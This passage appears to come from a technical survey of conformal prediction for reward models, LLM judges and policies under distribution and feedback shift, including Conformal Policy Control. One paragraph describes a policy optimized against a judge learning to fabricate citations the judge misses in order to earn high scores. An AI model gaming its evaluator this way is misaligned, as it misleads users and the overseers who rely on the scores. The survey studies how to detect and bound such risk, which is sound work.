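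A language model writes a response token by token, so the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose each token's ratio varied independently around 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The average squared ratio would be 1.01 per token and 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, for a 500-token response. The effective sample size would then be about 1/145 of the number of labels, or about seven for 1,000 labels. Real token ratios are not independent, and most may be very close to 1, so this example only illustrates how fast small differences can compound. (The discussion of RLHF below considers how much this affects policies trained with a KL penalty.) The best-of-n weight avoids this problem because it depends only on the response's rank and never exceeds n, however long the response is.

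Gan and colleagues avoid the curse by weighting short stretches of a sequence and filling in later rewards from a learned model. Their coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and it weakens as the model's errors grow. The approach seems a poor fit for a response that gets a single rating at the end, because the learned model would have to supply almost all of the reward.

### What one calibration set can guarantee

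Like the ordinary guarantee, the weighted one is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets and test points. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) shows that weighting often makes coverage vary more around the target from one calibration set to the next. The paper also bounds how far coverage can fall, but the bound contains an unknown constant, so a developer can't use it to certify a particular interval.

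*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) removes the constant with a short argument. The argument uses a slightly smaller cutoff that leaves out the mass at infinity, so any lower bound on coverage at that cutoff also applies to the original method.

1. Suppose the cutoff q from this calibration set covers less than 1 − α − γ of new cases.
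2. Then q lies below a fixed number t, the error size that exactly a share 1 − α − γ of new cases stay under (assuming that errors vary continuously).
3. By the definition of q, the calibration errors below t must carry at least 1 − α of the weight. On average they should carry only 1 − α − γ.
4. A sum of m independent terms has therefore strayed from its mean by at least γ per term. If no ratio exceeds B, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to exp(−2mγ²/B²).

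To get a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, the developer runs the method at a level above 1 − α, chosen so that the probability of drawing a calibration set with coverage below 1 − α is at most δ. Without this increase, coverage fell below a 95% target for 48% to 53% of calibration sets in Pournaderi's simulations with a smooth shift.

The bound in step 4 is very pessimistic if large ratios are rare. In Pournaderi's main example, a small group makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and about 1% of the new one, and nothing else changes. The ratio is about 21 inside the group and 0.99 outside it. Based on the maximum ratio, the effective number of labels is only a twenty-first of the actual number. But the group accounts for only about 1% of new cases, and a 95% interval may miss 5% of them. A sharper version of the bound depends mainly on the average ratio among the 5%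 of new cases with the largest ratios. That average is 5.2 in this example.

With 5,000 labels and δ = 0.05, a developer using the sharper formula has to raise the level from 95% to about 96.7%. Pournaderi's bounds that use only the maximum ratio would require an increase of more than the 5 points available, so the interval would cover the whole scale and the guarantee would be unusable.

An alternative is rejection sampling, which Wan, Li and Wu (2025) use for off-policy intervals in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*. It keeps each calibration example with probability w/B and discards the rest. The remaining examples are independent draws from the new distribution, so the developer can use a binomial bound like the one in *Trust or Escalate* and doesn't need an outcome model. However, only about m/B examples remain, and because the selection is random, two developers with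 the same data can get different intervals.

Pournaderi compared the two approaches on the small-group example, with a target of 95% and δ = 0.05. The table shows how much wider the median interval was than the plain weighted one. The weighted column uses a slightly tighter inequality than the formula above.

| Calibration labels | Weighted, raised level | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19% | 37% |
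| 5,000 | 10% | 18% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 8% |

Capping the ratios helps when labels are scarce. A cap of 1 removes the group's extra weight. This can raise the error rate by at most about one percentage point, so the developer aims for an error rate of 4% instead of 5%. Rejection sampling then keeps nearly every example, and at 2,000 labels its intervals were only 12% wider than the plain intervals.

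Best-of-n is a much less favorable case, because large ratios are common there. At n = 16, the tenth of new cases with the largest ratios have an average ratio of 15.2, close to the maximum of 16. With 1,000 labels, a 90% target and no shift, Pournaderi's large-sample formula gives a standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets of just under 1 percentage point. With best-of-16 weights, the standard deviation is 2.7 points if errors are unrelated to the weights, which is what 121 unweighted labels would give. If the largest errors all fall on the highest-scoring responses, it is 3.6 points, equivalent to 69 unweighted labels. The usual effective sample size is therefore too high in this second situation, which optimization tends to produce. Choosing the cutoff differently cannot avoid the basic loss. Pournaderi proves that, for any method with a single cutoff and any given shift,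 some error distribution makes coverage vary as much as the usual effective sample size implies, up to a constant factor.

For best-of-16, the developer can do rejection sampling without knowing u. For each labeled response, sample 15 new responses to the same prompt and keep the label only if the labeled response scores highest. This happens with probability u¹⁵, which equals w/B, so about 62 of 1,000 labels survive. To guarantee 90% coverage for 90% of calibration sets, the developer sets q to the third-largest of the 62 errors, which gives average coverage of about 95%. The weighted method would need a level of 98.6% for the same guarantee, and it could not give a finite interval with fewer than about 770 labels. Rejection sampling needs 22 surviving labels to give a finite interval, which means starting with about 350.

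But 62 ratings of responses chosen by best-of-16 would give the same guarantee as these 1,000. Reweighting is therefore a way to reuse existing labels, or to use one calibration set for several values of n. A developer who still has to pay for labels should collect them on the new policy's responses.

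## Estimating the likelihood ratio for text and new domains

For best-of-n sampling, the likelihood ratio is known because the developer controls how the system selects responses. Users choose their own prompts, so if a reward model calibrated on casual questions starts scoring answers to legal ones, the developer must estimate the ratio from two collections of text, one from each domain.

### Turning a classifier into weights

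The usual method needs unlabeled text from the new domain but no new ratings:

1. Mark a sample of old inputs with 0 and a sample of new inputs with 1.
2. Train a classifier to predict the mark. Let p(x) be its probability that input x is new.
3. Use the odds, ŵ(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)), as the weight.

By Bayes' rule, the true odds that an input is new equal the likelihood ratio times the ratio of the two sample sizes. The ratio of sample sizes is the same for every input, so it cancels in weighted conformal prediction. With samples of equal size, a prompt to which the classifier assigns a 0.8 probability of being new gets a weight of 4. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, train the classifier on data outside the calibration set, which keeps the weights independent of the calibration errors.

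How much coverage do errors in the weights cost? Rescale ŵ so that it averages 1 over the calibration distribution, as the true ratio w does. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ × average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)|,

where the average is also over the calibration distribution. The argument goes back to Lei and Candès, in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020), and it is short:

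1. The estimated weights are the exact likelihood ratio for some other input distribution, Q̂. If the new input came from Q̂, the weighted method would cover its label with probability at least 1 − α.
2. The new input really comes from Q. Under covariate shift, the total variation distance between the two cases is half the mean absolute difference between ŵ and w.
3. As in the earlier bound for unweighted intervals, coverage can fall by at most this distance.

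Suppose legal questions rise from 10% of prompts to 50%, and nothing else changes. The true ratio is 5 for legal questions and 0.56 for the rest. If the developer's estimates imply a legal share of 40%, the weights are 4 and 0.67. Half the mean absolute error in the weights is then 0.10, which lowers a 90% coverage guarantee to 80%. The actual loss of coverage is usually smaller. For example, if the intervals miss 20% of legal ratings and 3.3% of the others, coverage is 90% at the estimated mix and 88.3% at the true one.

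Without reweighting, every weight is 1 and the same bound guarantees only 50% coverage. Estimated weights improve the guarantee only if they are closer to the true ratio than a constant 1 is. A developer can't check this directly, because the bound contains the unknown ratio. For inputs with many dimensions, Ai and Ren propose a version whose lost coverage depends on the product of the error in the ratio and the error in an estimated quantile of the nonconformity scores. A good estimate of either can make up for a poor estimate of the other.

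### Why perfect separation gives useless weights

A classifier that separates the two collections perfectly produces useless weights. If it gives every calibration prompt a probability of 0.001 of being new and every new prompt 0.999, the weights are about 0.001 and 999. With 1,000 calibration labels, the calibration errors have a combined weight of about 1, so 99.9% of the probability is at infinity and the interval is the whole rating scale. A finite 90% interval would require about nine million labels.

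If the old and new prompts really have nothing in common, the whole rating scale is the correct interval. But the classifier can also separate them using differences unrelated to the reward model's errors. For example, the new prompts might all come through an app that adds a standard greeting. The errors may be distributed exactly as before, in which case ordinary unweighted intervals would still cover 90% of ratings, while the weighted method would return the whole scale. A flexible classifier can even separate two samples from the same distribution by memorizing them.

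Better classifiers therefore don't solve the problem. Most remedies replace the text with a summary Z, such as a vector, a few features or a group label, and estimate the ratio for Z. The proof of the weighted interval still works if the distribution of errors for a given Z is the same before and after the shift. Covariate shift in the full text does not imply this, because one value of Z covers many different texts, and the mix of those texts can change.

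### Weighting prompts by their embeddings

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence-embedding model to turn each prompt into 384 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings are close together. A classifier trained on these vectors supplies the weights. Even in 384 dimensions, the classifier can still separate the two domains almost perfectly. In weighted conformal prediction, the probability placed at infinity depends on the new prompt's own weight, which can be enormous. The method replaces that weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so all prompts from the new domain share one cutoff.

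This limits the probability placed at infinity to between 1/(N + 1) and 1/(√N + 1), where N is the effective sample size. At 90% coverage, the cutoff is therefore always finite if N is at least 81 and always infinite if N is below 9.

The change also removes a warning sign, since the ordinary weighted method returns the whole scale under perfect separation. With the change, if every calibration prompt has the same tiny weight, that weight cancels and the method returns the unweighted set. Lin and colleagues describe their method as becoming more conservative when calibration weights are uniformly low, but it does not when the largest weight is placed at infinity, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

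The coverage guarantee has a penalty like the one Barber and colleagues derived by swapping calibration examples with the new case. Here, the penalty is a weighted average of distances that depend only on the nonconformity scores. It is small if the prompts with large weights produce errors like those on the new prompt, but it is generally above zero even if the likelihood ratios are exactly right.

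Lin and colleagues measured coverage on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open language models, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. The new method raised median coverage for every model and made severe shortfalls less common but did not eliminate them. Its prediction sets were modestly larger. Other embedding models and classifiers gave similar results.

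Coverage rose most where it had been lowest, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the method adapts to the shift. But enlarging every set would also raise coverage most where it had been lowest, because there is more room to improve there. A comparison with ordinary sets of the same average size would show whether the method does more than enlarge the sets, but the tests don't include one.

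### Guarantees for a class of shifts

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) avoid estimating the ratio by building sets that keep their coverage under every shift in a chosen class. Their method lets the cutoff vary with the input, as Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, explain. With unlimited calibration data and α = 0.1, it works like this:

1. Choose a class of functions of the input, for instance all linear combinations of a few features.
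2. From this class, pick the cutoff function h(x) that minimizes the average *pinball loss* on the calibration errors. The loss is 0.9 per point by which an error exceeds the cutoff and 0.1 per point by which it falls below. (The best constant cutoff is simply the 90th percentile.)
3. At the minimum, adding a small multiple of any function g(x) in the class cannot reduce the loss. Raising the cutoff costs 0.1 per point where the interval already covers the label and saves 0.9 where it misses. These effects must balance, so the interval's coverage, averaged with weights g(x), is exactly 90%.
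4. If g is the likelihood ratio of some shift, this weighted average is the coverage after that shift.

The result holds for every likelihood ratio in the class at once, and the developer needs no data from the new domain. If the class contains only functions that are constant within each group of prompts, the method is equivalent to calibrating each group separately, which doesn't protect against changes within a group. A richer class covers more kinds of shift but needs more labels, because a flexible cutoff function can overfit a small calibration set.

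Joshi and colleagues use unlabeled data from the new domain to direct the method toward the shift that actually happened. They add a penalty on the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio w(x) and a multiple of the cutoff, βh(x). They can use this penalty without knowing w(x), which appears in only two terms when the square is expanded. The average of w(x)² doesn't depend on the cutoff, so they can drop it. The average of w(x)h(x) over old inputs equals the average of h(x) over new inputs, which they can estimate from unlabeled text.

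As steps 3 and 4 show, a cutoff proportional to the ratio gives the right coverage once the pinball loss has set its scale. It also makes intervals widest for the inputs that have become more common, whether or not the errors there are large. The strength of the penalty determines how close the cutoff comes to being proportional to the ratio. Joshi and colleagues choose this strength by cross-validation, without labels from the new domain.

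The guarantee requires covariate shift and a function class that contains the true ratio w. If the class doesn't contain w, coverage with unlimited data falls short of the target by at most the root-mean-square distance from w to the nearest function in the class. Finite samples add error terms that shrink as both labeled and unlabeled data accumulate.

The main test used RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from different laboratory experiments. Each of 14 experiments in turn served as the new domain, and the class consisted of linear functions of an image model's internal features. The table gives the average distance of coverage from the 90% target, in either direction:

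| Method | Average deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 5.36 |
| Protection against a worst-case shift | 5.25 |
| Weighted, ratio from a classifier | 4.03 |
| Weighted, with the product-of-errors property | 2.62 |
| Likelihood-ratio regularization | 1.56 |

Weights from a classifier removed only a quarter of the deviation, while regularization removed about 70% with prediction sets of similar size. Joshi and colleagues did not run tests on text. For a reward model, the natural function class would be linear functions of its last hidden layer, but it is not known whether these can approximate the likelihood ratio between two domains.

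### Reweighting judgment states

Embeddings describe what a text is about, which may have little to do with whether a judge scores it correctly. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, introduced *robust weighted conformal inference* (RoWCI) to address this. RoWCI converts each input into a structured "judgment state", a summary meant to explain the judge's errors, and computes the weights from these states. An irrelevant greeting doesn't affect the weights unless it changes the state.

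The workshop paper reports coverage closer to the target than other calibration methods achieve when the judged model, the response policy or the topic changes. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) use RoWCI while training a policy. They measured about 93% coverage at a 90% target in a synthetic word-choice task, with five word features as the state. They explicitly assume that every state that occurs after the shift was possible before it, and that the distribution of labels for a given state stays approximately the same.

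The second premise can fail badly under optimization. Suppose responses in the state "fluent, high judge score" are right 90% of the time before optimization and 60% after. If the state is as common as before, its likelihood ratio is 1, so reweighting does not correct for the drop. In this state, the coverage of a prediction set containing only "right" falls from 90% to 60%.

This can happen even when covariate shift holds for the full text. Suppose a fluent, high-scoring response is wrong exactly when it contains a fabricated citation, and the share of these responses with such a citation rises from 10% to 40%. Each response would still get the same label, but the mix of responses within the state has changed. Training a policy against the judge's score can push it in this direction, because fabricating a citation that the judge doesn't detect is an easy way to get a high score.

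Comparing state frequencies cannot reveal the problem. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes more generally that some failures of weighted methods are invisible to every unlabeled diagnostic and can be found only with a labeled audit. In this example, the audit can be small. If the developer checks 30 new responses in the state and investigates when at least 7 are wrong, they will investigate 98% of the time if accuracy has fallen to 60%, and 3% of the time if it is still 90%.

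One solution is to use a richer state. If the state also records whether the citations are real, the labels for each state are stable again. Responses with a fabricated citation then get a weight of 4, the others get 0.67, and the weighted method restores coverage.

But each added feature makes the weights less stable. The weights of 4 and 0.67 cut the effective sample size to half the number of labels. With five independent features that each shift this much, 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 31, and with ten they are equivalent to about one. Adding enough features to describe every possible error amounts to using the full text, which brings back perfect separation. Capping the largest weights, as Lee and colleagues do in their synthetic task, stabilizes the weights but moves them away from the true ratio, and that error lowers the coverage that the bound guarantees.

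A state made of the right few features would avoid this trade-off. However, the developer has to choose those features based on errors seen before optimization, when the fabrications that matter later may have been too rare to notice.

### Groups of uncertain proportion

Once the developer has divided the inputs into a few groups, estimating the ratio only requires counting. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, account for the uncertainty in these counts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 old prompts are about coding, against 200 of 1,000 new ones. The estimated ratio is 2. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the two shares run from 8.2% to 12.0% and from 17.6% to 22.6%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.8. (The method makes the intervals somewhat wider, so that they hold for all groups simultaneously.)

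CS-WCP keeps a label in the prediction set if any combination of ratios within these ranges would keep it. It needs to try only one combination for each label, using the top of the range for groups where more weight helps keep the label and the bottom for groups where more weight helps exclude it.

The guarantee is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − δ − τ − κ.

Here δ, which the developer chooses, is the chance that the confidence intervals miss a true share. τ is the total variation distance between the new inputs and the old inputs reweighted by the true group ratios, so it measures changes within groups. κ is the average change in the label distribution for a given input, and it is zero under covariate shift.

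The fabricated citations show how much τ can lower the coverage guarantee. If every response is in the state "fluent, high judge score", the share with a fabricated citation rises by 30 percentage points, so τ = 0.3. With α = 0.1, the guarantee falls to 60% minus δ, which is consistent with the actual coverage of 60%.

Shihab and Afrin tested prediction sets for whether a language-model judge's verdict is correct. In 336 constructed shifts, only the proportions of known groups changed. For 336 natural shifts between tasks, they clustered the texts into three groups. The target coverage was 90%, and a "shortfall" is a shift on which measured coverage was below that.

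| Shifts | Method | Coverage | Average set size (maximum 2) | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Ordinary conformal | 95.4% | 1.65 | 44 |
| Constructed | Classifier weights | 95.7% | 1.66 | 38 |
| Constructed | True group ratios | 96.4% | 1.70 | 27 |
| Constructed | CS-WCP | 97.3% | 1.74 | 13 |
| Natural | Ordinary conformal | 88.2% | 1.61 | 128 |
| Natural | Classifier weights | 90.0% | 1.65 | 112 |
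| Natural | Estimated group ratios | 95.1% | 1.84 | 59 |
| Natural | CS-WCP | 96.2% | 1.87 | 48 |

Most of the gain on the constructed shifts comes from larger sets. When Shihab and Afrin ran the ordinary method at a 92.5% target, its sets had the same average size as CS-WCP's, and it had 16 shortfalls, only three more than CS-WCP. On the natural shifts, CS-WCP's sets are close to useless. If none are empty, an average size of 1.87 means that 87% contain both labels. All of the misses, which are 3.8% of cases, must then fall in the remaining 13%, so about 29% of the single-label sets are wrong. Ordinary conformal prediction produces more single-label sets, and about 30% of them are wrong.

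Shihab and Afrin prove that if the distribution of labels for a given input may change arbitrarily, any method that guarantees 90% coverage without using labels must return sets with an average size of at least 1.8. A trivial procedure that ignores the data already achieves this size.

Labels from the new domain can at least show that the assumptions are wrong. Comparing accuracy within groups before and after a shift gives a lower bound on τ + κ. This bound was positive for 16 of the 336 natural shifts (3 after correcting for multiple testing) and never exceeded 0.074. The penalty may still be large when the bound is zero, because the audit may have had too few labels to detect it.

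### When the shift is too large to certify

When the calibration data is too unlike the new domain, a method that outputs prediction sets returns every label, and a selective method accepts nothing. Neither result helps a developer who needs the judge to decide half of all comparisons. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore require two guarantees: at most a share α of the accepted answers are wrong, and the system accepts at least a share β of the new cases. The method tests a list of thresholds fixed in advance. If it can't establish both guarantees for any one threshold, it does not certify the system.

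Bounding the error requires labeled examples from the old domain, while checking the acceptance rate requires only unlabeled examples from the new one. More examples of both kinds are needed as the target acceptance rate approaches the largest rate achievable at error rate α. In simulations, halving the gap between these two rates roughly quadrupled the number of labels needed.

Certification is much rarer when the ratio must be estimated. In a grid of 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified 583 when it knew the true ratios and 8 when it estimated them from groups fixed in advance. None of these certificates was false. Treating estimated ratios as exact produced statistically significant violations in 662 settings. Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove that no amount of data is enough in general if the developer knows only an upper limit on the ratios, because the samples can leave the ratio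 undetermined in the region that matters.

They also tried the method on a real change of domain, from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) to NewsQA (questions about news articles), and it gave no guarantee. A later analysis estimated that the achievable acceptance rate was below the required minimum for every combination of targets tested, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped. The developer would have to accept fewer cases, tolerate more errors or improve the model's answers to questions about news.

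## Guarantees for a policy chosen with the calibration data

A developer whose system fails certification will probably adjust the policy and test it again on the same labels. The labels then influence which policy the developer deploys. This is feedback covariate shift, and likelihood ratios computed as if the policy were fixed no longer give valid weights.

### Why the safest-looking candidate misleads

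The winner's curse affects the choice of a policy as well as the choice of a response. Suppose a developer wants a policy that gives harmful responses to at most 10% of prompts, and has ten candidates whose true rates are all 12%. Reweighting the calibration labels gives an estimate of each candidate's rate, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Each candidate has a 16% chance of an estimate below 10%. If the ten errors were independent, there would be an 82% chance that at least one estimate fell below 10%, and the lowest estimate would average 8.9%. Estimates from one calibration set share some of their error, so the real effect is usually smaller.

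The coverage proof for the weighted interval fails for the same reason. It compares the orders in which the examples could have arrived and uses the same likelihood ratio w(x) for all of them. If a calibration example had swapped places with the new case, the calibration set would have been different, and the developer might have chosen another policy with a different likelihood ratio.

A developer could calibrate on labels that weren't used to choose the policy, which would reduce the problem to ordinary covariate shift. But ten policy updates would then require ten new calibration sets. The methods below are meant to reuse the same labels.

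### One round of design

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gave the first coverage guarantee for this kind of feedback. Its example is an engineer who measures some proteins, fits a model to the measurements, and uses the model to propose a better protein. The measurements determine both the model and the distribution of proposals.

Their method is a version of full conformal prediction. To weight example i, they swap it with the new case, refit the model, and compute how likely the design procedure would be to propose example i using the refitted model. They divide this by the probability of example i under the original distribution. Since the new label is unknown, they repeat the calculation for every candidate label. With 96 measurements and a grid of 111 labels, this would take more than 10,000 model fits, but a shortcut for ridge regression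 needs only 97.

Coverage is then at least 1 − α for any design procedure that ignores the order of the data and proposes only inputs that the original distribution could have produced. The engineer must be able to compute the procedure's probabilities, which is realistic when they wrote the procedure.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on a dataset with measured brightness for all 8,192 combinations of 13 changes to a fluorescent protein. They sampled proposals with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). This distribution has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, where λ is one over the penalty coefficient. On blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But with 96 or 192 measurements and the largest λ, many intervals spanned the entire range of brightness.

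In this experiment, ordinary covariate-shift weights often gave wider intervals, so ignoring the feedback did not cause undercoverage. The two sets of weights were most similar when changing one measurement had little effect on the proposals.

### Permutation weights

A policy in training goes through many rounds, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the argument to this case. As in the proof for covariate shift, they start from a shuffled list of all the examples. The probability that example i is the new one is

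(total density of the orders in which i comes last) / (total density of all orders).

Using these probabilities as the weights gives coverage of at least 1 − α by the same argument as before. The data must have a joint density but need not be exchangeable.

Suppose the reference policy writes a long response half of the time, and the developer collects two rated responses as calibration examples. If both are good, the developer switches to a policy that writes long responses 90% of the time. Otherwise, the developer keeps the reference policy. Consider three examples, all long responses, where A and B are good and C is bad.

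| New case | Calibration examples | Policy in use | Chance of a long response | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | Reference | 50% | 26% |
| B | A and C | Reference | 50% | 26% |
| C | A and B | New policy | 90% | 47% |

Each row stands for two orders, because swapping the two calibration examples changes nothing. The factors for the first two draws and for the ratings are the same in every order, so they cancel. The weights are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, each divided by 1.9.

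If the policy were fixed, each of the three responses would have weight one third, since all are long. But the bad response has a more than one-third chance of being the new one, because the developer switches policy only when the calibration set doesn't contain it. Suppose the developer has seen A and B and wants 60% coverage. With equal weights, the two calibration scores account for 67% of the probability, so the method could exclude the label "bad". With the correct weights, they account for only 53%, so "bad" has to stay in the prediction set.

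The general formula is rarely usable because the developer has to know the probability of every possible order of the data. Ten calibration examples and one new case have about 40 million orders. Under covariate shift, the label probabilities cancel, which leaves only the policies' probabilities. Independent initial examples reduce the number of terms further, but after five rounds starting from 32 examples, the exact calculation still has about 52 million. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the most recent rounds.

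With that approximation, the new intervals maintained the target coverage over five to ten rounds of protein design and 70 steps of active learning, in which a model chooses the examples to label next. Methods that corrected for only one round of feedback, or for none, fell below the target. When the predictor was a neural network, some of the new intervals were infinitely wide.

### Conformal Policy Control

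Permutation weights give valid intervals for whatever policy a known procedure produces. A developer who then uses those intervals to choose another policy creates a new dependence on the calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. Its method limits a policy's *risk*, which is its average loss, instead of covering each label. The loss of a response can be any number between 0 and a maximum B, for instance 1 if the response is misleading and 0 if it isn't.

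The developer starts with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is at most α, and an optimized policy π₁, whose risk is unknown. The candidates lie between the two:

π^(β)(response | prompt) ∝ min(π₁(response | prompt), β · π₀(response | prompt)).

Here β is a cap on the ratio of new to old probability, not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The capped probabilities must be rescaled to sum to 1. If β is below the smallest ratio, the cap applies to every response and the result is the safe policy. If β is above the largest ratio, the result is the optimized policy.

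Suppose that for every prompt the safe policy writes a plain answer 80% of the time, a detailed one 15% and a flattering one 5%. The optimized policy writes them 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. Under either policy, 2% of plain answers, 5% of detailed answers and 40% of flattering answers are misleading.

| Cap β | Plain | Detailed | Flattering | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 80% | 15% | 5% | 4.4% |
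| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 13.0% |
| 8 or more | 20% | 40% | 40% | 18.4% |

For a tolerance of 10%, the best cap is slightly above 2. The developer doesn't know the risks in the last column, so the method estimates them from labeled responses by the safe policy:

1. Start with the smallest β.
2. Give each calibration response the weight wᵢ = π^(β)/π₀. Let w_max be the largest weight that any new response could have.
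3. Estimate the risk as (w₁ℓ₁ + … + w_mℓ_m + w_max·B) / (w₁ + … + w_m + w_max), where ℓᵢ is the loss of response i. The extra term assumes the worst about the new case, much like the point at infinity in weighted conformal prediction.
4. If the estimate is at most α, increase β and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last β that passed.
5. To answer a prompt, sample a response from the optimized policy and accept it with probability min(1, β·π₀/π₁). If it is rejected, sample again.

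Searching upward from the safe end matters because risk may not rise steadily with β. Choosing the largest passing β from the whole range could select an isolated value that passed by chance.

In the example, the worst-case term adds about 3 percentage points to the estimate at β = 2 with 100 labels, and 0.3 points with 1,000. The search would therefore tend to stop near β = 1 with 100 labels and just below 2 with 1,000. At β = 2, step 5 accepts every plain answer, 75% of the detailed ones and 25% of the flattering ones. It accepts 60% overall, so each accepted answer takes about 1.7 samples on average. For small β, sampling from the safe policy is more efficient.

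A developer could also keep the policy near its starting point with a KL penalty, but would have to find by trial and error which coefficient gives an acceptable risk. Here the developer sets the acceptable risk directly and needs no labels on the optimized policy's responses.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy satisfies

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

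The *stability term* ε is the average change in the chosen β when one calibration example is replaced, as a fraction of the smaller of the two β values. With α = 0.1 and B = 1, an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 10.9%, and an ε of 0.05 gives 14.5%.

The proof has three main steps:

1. Suppose we knew the new case's loss and weight. The same search would then find a cap β* such that every fixed cap up to β* has a risk of at most α.
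2. The actual search uses the worst possible loss and weight instead. This can only raise the estimates, so it stops at or before β*.
3. The chosen β is not fixed, however, because it depends on which example was the new one. Changing β by some factor changes the probability of any response by at most that factor. A stable β therefore gives almost the same policy whichever example was new, and ε limits the remaining difference.

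The extra term is not just an artifact of the proof. For the related problem of choosing a threshold that affects the loss itself, Prinster and colleagues construct three loss functions for which the same kind of search gives a risk of 1.5α.

In the example with 1,000 labels, risk rises slowly with β, so replacing one harmless detailed answer with a misleading one moves the stopping point by about 12%. Most replacements move it much less, and a rough calculation puts ε between 1% and 3%. The theorem then guarantees a risk of at most about 11% to 13%, rather than 10%.

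The theorem also has several conditions:

- The safe policy's true risk is at most α, and it passes the test in step 4. With α = 0.1 and B = 1, passing takes at least nine labels even if every loss is zero.
- Every policy can produce the same responses. The developer can ensure this by mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimized one.
- The distribution of prompts and the losses for a given prompt and response do not change. If users start asking legal questions, the guarantee no longer applies.
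- The weights are exact.

The published implementation doesn't meet the last condition. After the first round, exact weights would require a sum over orders, so the implementation treats all earlier responses as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. It also takes w_max from a sample of responses, which may not include the true maximum. It estimates one scaling constant for all prompts, but a system that samples until it has an answer to each prompt needs a separate constant for each one. The experiments therefore test an approximation of the theorem's method, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

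### Experiments with controlled policies

The medical question-answering experiment tests the upward search without any change of policy. Prinster and colleagues split answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo into claims and removed those below a confidence threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase or decrease this loss because it can remove true claims as well as false ones. Across 25 random splits, the average loss stayed at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as two more cautious alternatives, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the measured losses reflect its judgments.

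The active-learning experiment does involve feedback. Over ten rounds on each of three datasets, a model selected records to label from a pool, favoring those where its predictions were uncertain. Prinster and colleagues marked unusual records as infeasible more often, so selecting uncertain records led the model to more infeasible ones. Policy control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without control. But they had deliberately given infeasible records noisier labels, so avoiding those records could be expected to reduce error.

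The sequence-optimization experiment is the closest to RLHF. The policy was a language model with 14 million parameters that wrote sequences of 32 tokens. A synthetic test function, modeled on protein design problems, scored each sequence and marked some as infeasible. After each round, the experimenters tuned the model with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. With policy control, the experimenters could hold that share near a chosen level while scores improved.

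Moderate control, which tolerated more than 60% infeasible outputs, led to slightly better scores than no control, probably because fewer attempts went to infeasible sequences. This result is little evidence of how much a 5% or 10% limit would lower scores. The experiment was also easier than RLHF because a program could check every output exactly, with no disagreement among raters.

### High-probability control

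The theorem bounds only the average risk over calibration sets. In the example with 1,000 labels, the deployed policy's true risk would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points across calibration sets, and it would exceed 10% for roughly two sets in five.

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (November 2026), Guo, Prinster and colleagues aim to keep risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ in every round. They estimate the risk of each candidate in a finite list, then add a safety margin q, chosen so that with probability 1 − δ no candidate's true risk exceeds its estimate by more than q. The developer may deploy any candidate whose estimate plus q is at most α, and falls back on a known safe policy if there is none.

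The margin holds for all candidates at once, so the guarantee still applies to whichever one is chosen. In the opening example, with ten independent estimates and δ = 0.1, the margin would be about 4.6 points, so a candidate would need an estimate of at most 5.4% to pass. If all ten candidates had a true risk just above 10%, at least one of them would pass only about 10% of the time.

To find q, Guo and colleagues simulate the estimation error. They multiply each example's contribution to the estimate by a random number from a normal distribution, add up the results for each candidate, and record the largest sum. They repeat this many times and set q to the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded sums. The distribution of these sums matches the true distribution of the largest error only as the amount of data grows, so the guarantee is asymptotic. It also requires a fixed list of candidates, action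 probabilities that stay above some positive minimum, and past policies that converge in a suitable sense.

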